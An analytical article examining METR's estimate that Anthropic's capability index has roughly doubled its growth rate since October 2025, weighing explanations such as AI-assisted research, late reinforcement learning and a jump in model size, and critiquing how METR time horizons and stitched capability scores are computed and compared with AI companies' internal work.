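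METR estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At this rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends on the method as well as the data. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

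METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

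METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details on bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

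METR published a companion paper on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Public ECI scores provide a partial check on the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. The table shows the pace after that, depending on which model ends the comparison:

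| Last model included | ECI | Points per year since Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 157.7 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | 24 | 1.9 |

The last row agrees with METR's estimate. But two models released less than two weeks apart give ratios of 1.3 and 1.7, so the public record is too sparse to measure the acceleration well.

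### AI as the cause

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, accepts that AI is the main cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for the overall pace to double.

In their central estimates, Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 of the yearly 0.55 units to better methods and 0.25 to extra compute. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total to 1.10 requires methods to contribute 0.85, nearly three times the original 0.30. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

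Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, finding new methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

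The agreement between those two numbers is weak evidence, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square root. Making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times the labour if the two inputs matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. It takes about 4 times the labour if the exponent is 0.7, and about 21 times if it is 0.3.

Cotra's larger concern is that better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models sooner. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR's 1.9 figure does not test for this feedback loop, because it compares the slopes of two straight lines. A trend that keeps getting steeper after October 2025 would be evidence for the loop.

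Some informed forecasters had expected a much smaller effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Hiring may also account for part of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

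### Reinforcement learning at different dates

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread on the same forum, offered a different explanation after METR's report came out: the 2024 acceleration at the frontier happened mainly at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. Progress at Anthropic did not accelerate that year, but it did in late 2025.

On this account, each company's pace roughly doubled once. If AI agents had caused a separate acceleration in 2025, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it is not. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both changes, if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. Few people credited AI agents with the 2024 change, because agents were not good enough then.

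Epoch AI's published scores support much of this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus, and by about 13 points a year from then until September 2025. There is therefore no clear break in 2024. OpenAI's best score rose by nearly 16 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI sped up, because its earlier pace was about 2 points a year if measured from GPT-4 but about 10 if measured from InstructGPT in January 2022.

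Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out too early to fit this explanation easily. It was released in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's best model of four months earlier. Over the next seven months, the company's best score rose by only 5 points. Reinforcement learning could therefore explain the later acceleration only if Anthropic greatly expanded or improved it in late 2025.

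METR's finding about compute does not rule that out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total any faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR figures for training compute in each area, so METR may have been able to check for such a shift, but the figures are not public.

The frontier can also start rising faster when a new company takes the lead, even if no company speeds up. Suppose company A is at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while company B is at 140 and gains 20. The best score rises by 10 points in the first year, when A leads, and by 20 in the second, when B leads. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

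This effect could make the industry's trend steeper as Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, but it cannot explain the 1.9 figure, which compares Anthropic only with its own past.

### A jump in model size

Another possibility is that Anthropic made a single jump by training a larger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that this model was 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. If AECI and ECI points are the same size, Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that a 5.8-point jump takes about four times as much training compute.

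Mowshowitz acknowledges that a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, could explain the scores of the released models alone. It does not explain the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which kept rising faster than the old trend. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the scores fit well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to make use of a better model, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model, which gave a ratio of 1.69. By these fits, about a quarter of the apparent acceleration comes from the jump and the rest from a faster pace.

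Recent models other than the Mythos models improved even faster, by 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. One possible reason is distillation from Mythos, which would give only a temporary gain because the smaller models would soon catch up with Mythos. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

Steady growth in compute is too slow to explain the new pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, although this includes the cost of serving users. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, fourfold growth in training compute adds between 5 and 6 points a year. To raise the pace from 15 points a year to 29 through compute alone, compute would have to grow about 120-fold a year. METR also concludes that steady growth in compute is not the explanation.

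### Data that could decide between the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Cause | Anthropic's future scores | Other developers | Anthropic's training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | The trend stays steep and may steepen further | Those with strong internal agents speed up too, including OpenAI for a second time | Methods improve faster at constant compute |
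| Reinforcement learning arrived late | No second acceleration, and perhaps a slowdown | Each speeds up once, when it expands this training | Its share of compute rises sharply in late 2025 |
| A larger model | The old pace returns after the jump | Each jumps when it trains a much larger model | Mythos used far more compute than the trend implies |

OpenAI's best score rose by 14.7 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, about the same as the general reasoning trend. This is some early evidence for the reinforcement-learning explanation, because OpenAI also had capable agents during that year. GPT-6 Astra then scored 3 to 4 points above the trend, which could be the start of a second acceleration, but one model is not enough to establish that.

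Benchmarks that developers do not train for would also help, because faster research should eventually raise scores on many kinds of task, while reinforcement learning on checkable problems should help most with similar tasks. An updated analysis of WeirdML would be informative, since WeirdML scores showed no change of pace up to April 2026.

Anthropic could get the most direct evidence by using its own records to train models of the same size with its methods from October 2025 and from October 2026. Each model would get the same amount of pretraining compute and the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, so any difference in performance would come from better methods and data. Anthropic would still have to work out how many of those improvements its researchers could have found as quickly without AI, for example by having some teams work without it for a time.

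A change in pace will take longer to detect from public scores. If Anthropic returned from 29 points a year to 15, its best model would be 3.5 points below the current trend after three months, which is about the uncertainty in a top model's score. After six months the gap would be 7 points. Compounding would be even harder to see at first. If the pace doubled over a year, from 29 points a year to 58, the best score would be 3 points above a straight line after six months and 13 points above it after a year.

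## From capability scores to tasks and real work

A reader can't tell from a capability score of 2.65 what a model can do. Researchers have tried to make such scores meaningful by converting them into the length of task a model can complete, and by placing groups of people on the same scale. Converting scores to task length works fairly well for self-contained software tasks. It gives much longer task lengths than AI companies report for their own staff's work, though part of that gap comes from differences in measurement.

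### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models by their time horizon at a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes in detail the three steps METR uses to calculate it.

METR first times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

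Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The constant a reflects how good the model is, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The last step is to find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is t = 2^(a/b). An invented model with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.6 would have these success rates:

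| Human time for the task | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR calculates both figures without using the time the model spends working.

A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks overall, but it solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never, so trying again often won't help. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% would be.

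### Converting a capability score into minutes

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons. They used about 60% of the models that appeared in both sets of data and tested the line on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. The resulting formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58)

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. The 18 with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. The programming test SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

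For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives exp(9.78 − 4.58) = 181 minutes, or about three hours. METR had measured 138 minutes. In January 2026 it raised that to 214, so the formula's answer went from too high to too low without any change in the formula. The table makes the same comparison for other models:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's first estimate | METR's revised estimate |
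|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | – |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula is least accurate for the two Claude models, whose measured horizons are 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as predicted. This is consistent with the models' relative strength in software, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

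The formula is exponential, so small errors in capability become large errors in the time horizon. A capability difference of 0.2 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.2), or about 2.1. The horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. The horizon at the top of Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is three times the horizon at the bottom.

The paper gives two doubling times for the frontier, about 5 months in the main text and about 4 in a footnote. With capability rising by 0.55 units a year, the calculation is

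ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months

so the footnote is right. A doubling time of five months would require a rise of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the 95% interval. The top of the interval, 0.67, gives 3.4 months.

Long forecasts are even more sensitive. Ho and colleagues forecast about 4.4 units for October 2028, which they convert into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours. At 4.5 units it gives nearly 17 calendar weeks, so the published figure probably uses calendar weeks. Reading it as 17 weeks of a person's work would understate the forecast about fourfold.

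The formula must also be extrapolated far beyond its data for current models. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 equals about 3.66 units, which implies a horizon of roughly 125 hours, or three working weeks, whereas the longest tasks in the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours.

### How firm the horizons are

METR's figures change when it changes the tasks or the calculation. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228. The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cut that of one early GPT-4 version by 57%. Together these changes made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

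*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 model runs that appear in both versions, so the two do not independently confirm the trend.

Time horizon estimates are least reliable at the top of the range, where the tasks are longest. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The model could do most of the tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

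METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

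The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles, and growth from one model to the next doesn't change. Only an error that varies with task length affects the trend. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, and an ordinary engineer would need twice as long on a 16-hour task but no longer on a one-minute task. The two tasks are about 10 doublings apart on METR's figures and 11 on the corrected ones, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for more.

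Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced log₂ t in METR's equation with a flexible rising curve, shared by all models, whose steepness could vary with task length. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models.

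Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted held-out results better than a METR method with a common slope on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

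They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore nearly a chart of general ability on software tasks, which helps to explain why the stitched scores line up with it so well. The conversion into human time is the least certain part. The near-straight relationship may not continue for tasks of several days or weeks, where another flat or steep stretch could appear.

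The past data also do not determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves that describe METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, which amounts to about tenfold growth in a year. The update also includes METR's own capability index, the MCI.

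Models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

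METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless METR's staff set a higher standard for using a test than for passing the task. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a clear right answer to remain hard to establish.

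Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check probably explains part of the difference. Such problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, and time horizons and stitched scores both rely heavily on them. A close match between the two measures is therefore no evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

### People on the stitched scale

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried another way to give capability scores a meaning. It collected published human results on the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues had used, treated each group of people as if it were a model, and refitted the scale:

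| People | Capability | When leading models passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not by March 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Not by March 2026 |

GPT-5 scores 2.81 on this version of the scale. If the trend continues, leading models would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

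For most groups, these positions depend on only two to four scores. The table of technical results lists two for top performers, both 90%. One is from a leading player of GeoBench, an image benchmark, and the other is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The skilled generalists' 40% on MATH came from one computer science student. On the science test GPQA Diamond, generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which the stitching equation does not account for.

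The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are in the fit. The Lab dropped 8 of the 38 because people find them easy and models have historically done badly on them. With all 38, average humans ranked above both generalists and domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which count as difficult on a scale based on model performance, while the experts had taken the science tests. People who can answer a doctoral-level chemistry question can nearly always answer a common-sense one too, but models often can't, so a single scale can't measure both people and models without distortion.

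The two ways of interpreting capability also conflict. Putting the domain experts' 2.54 into Ho and colleagues' formula gives a time horizon of about two hours, yet experts routinely complete projects that take weeks. Their score measures how well they answer benchmark questions, and the formula was fitted only to models. One reader of the Lab's results similarly noted that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Lab warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long, repeated effort of real jobs.

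### Comparing benchmarks with work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers a more direct test, comparing time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, were 111 and 114 times as long.

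Those ratios match each company's figure with the ECI of the corresponding model. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

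OpenAI's own account sounds more favourable. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes the performance of OpenAI's coding agents as uneven. Newsroom America reports that the company also acknowledges its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

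An AI intern can handle tasks of several days and still have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because a model can succeed at some long tasks while failing more than a fifth of short ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If this figure and the 12-minute horizon describe the same work, a logistic curve through both has a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly 11 times the 80% horizon.

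The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of success rate. In the invented example at the start, the 50% horizon was only five times the 80% one. If benchmark horizons follow that pattern, OpenAI's 33-fold gap at 80% success shrinks to about 15-fold at 50%. That is still much larger than the factor of about two by which the score-to-horizon formula differed from METR's measurements.

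Horizons at 80% are also harder to estimate. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, explains that its curve has only two constants, so it cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Part of Naam's ratio could therefore come from errors in the benchmark horizons.

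The two kinds of horizon also measure different things. METR uses fixed tasks with written instructions and automatic scoring, and it repairs or removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Employees assign whatever their projects require, and some of those tasks may be unclear or impossible. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics have raised, and a calculation shows how much they could matter. Take the invented model with a two-hour horizon and suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length:

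| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 80 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 67 minutes | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its former value, although the model is just as capable as before. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. An outsider would need to know how often skilled people fail at the same tasks before attributing the whole gap to the models. The low horizon is still useful to a manager who wants to know how often delegated work will be completed.

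Naam also addresses the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data. The first objection has some merit because the ECI covers much more than research and software. A lead for Anthropic would explain little of the gap, because Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point advantage over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a horizon about twice as long, and Naam's 33-fold figure already uses matched models. Anthropic could have a larger lead internally, but outsiders cannot tell because it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment.

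No single correction factor would turn benchmark horizons into forecasts of real work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). So the type of work can matter as much as its length. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also cite an earlier METR study that found the same for video understanding.

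A company could settle much of the disagreement by giving the same model both METR's tasks and a random sample of its employees' assignments. It would have to time skilled people on both sets and count their failures as well as the model's. Publishing the full curve of success against task length for each type of work would also show whether the gap is mostly at 80% success or just as wide at 50%.
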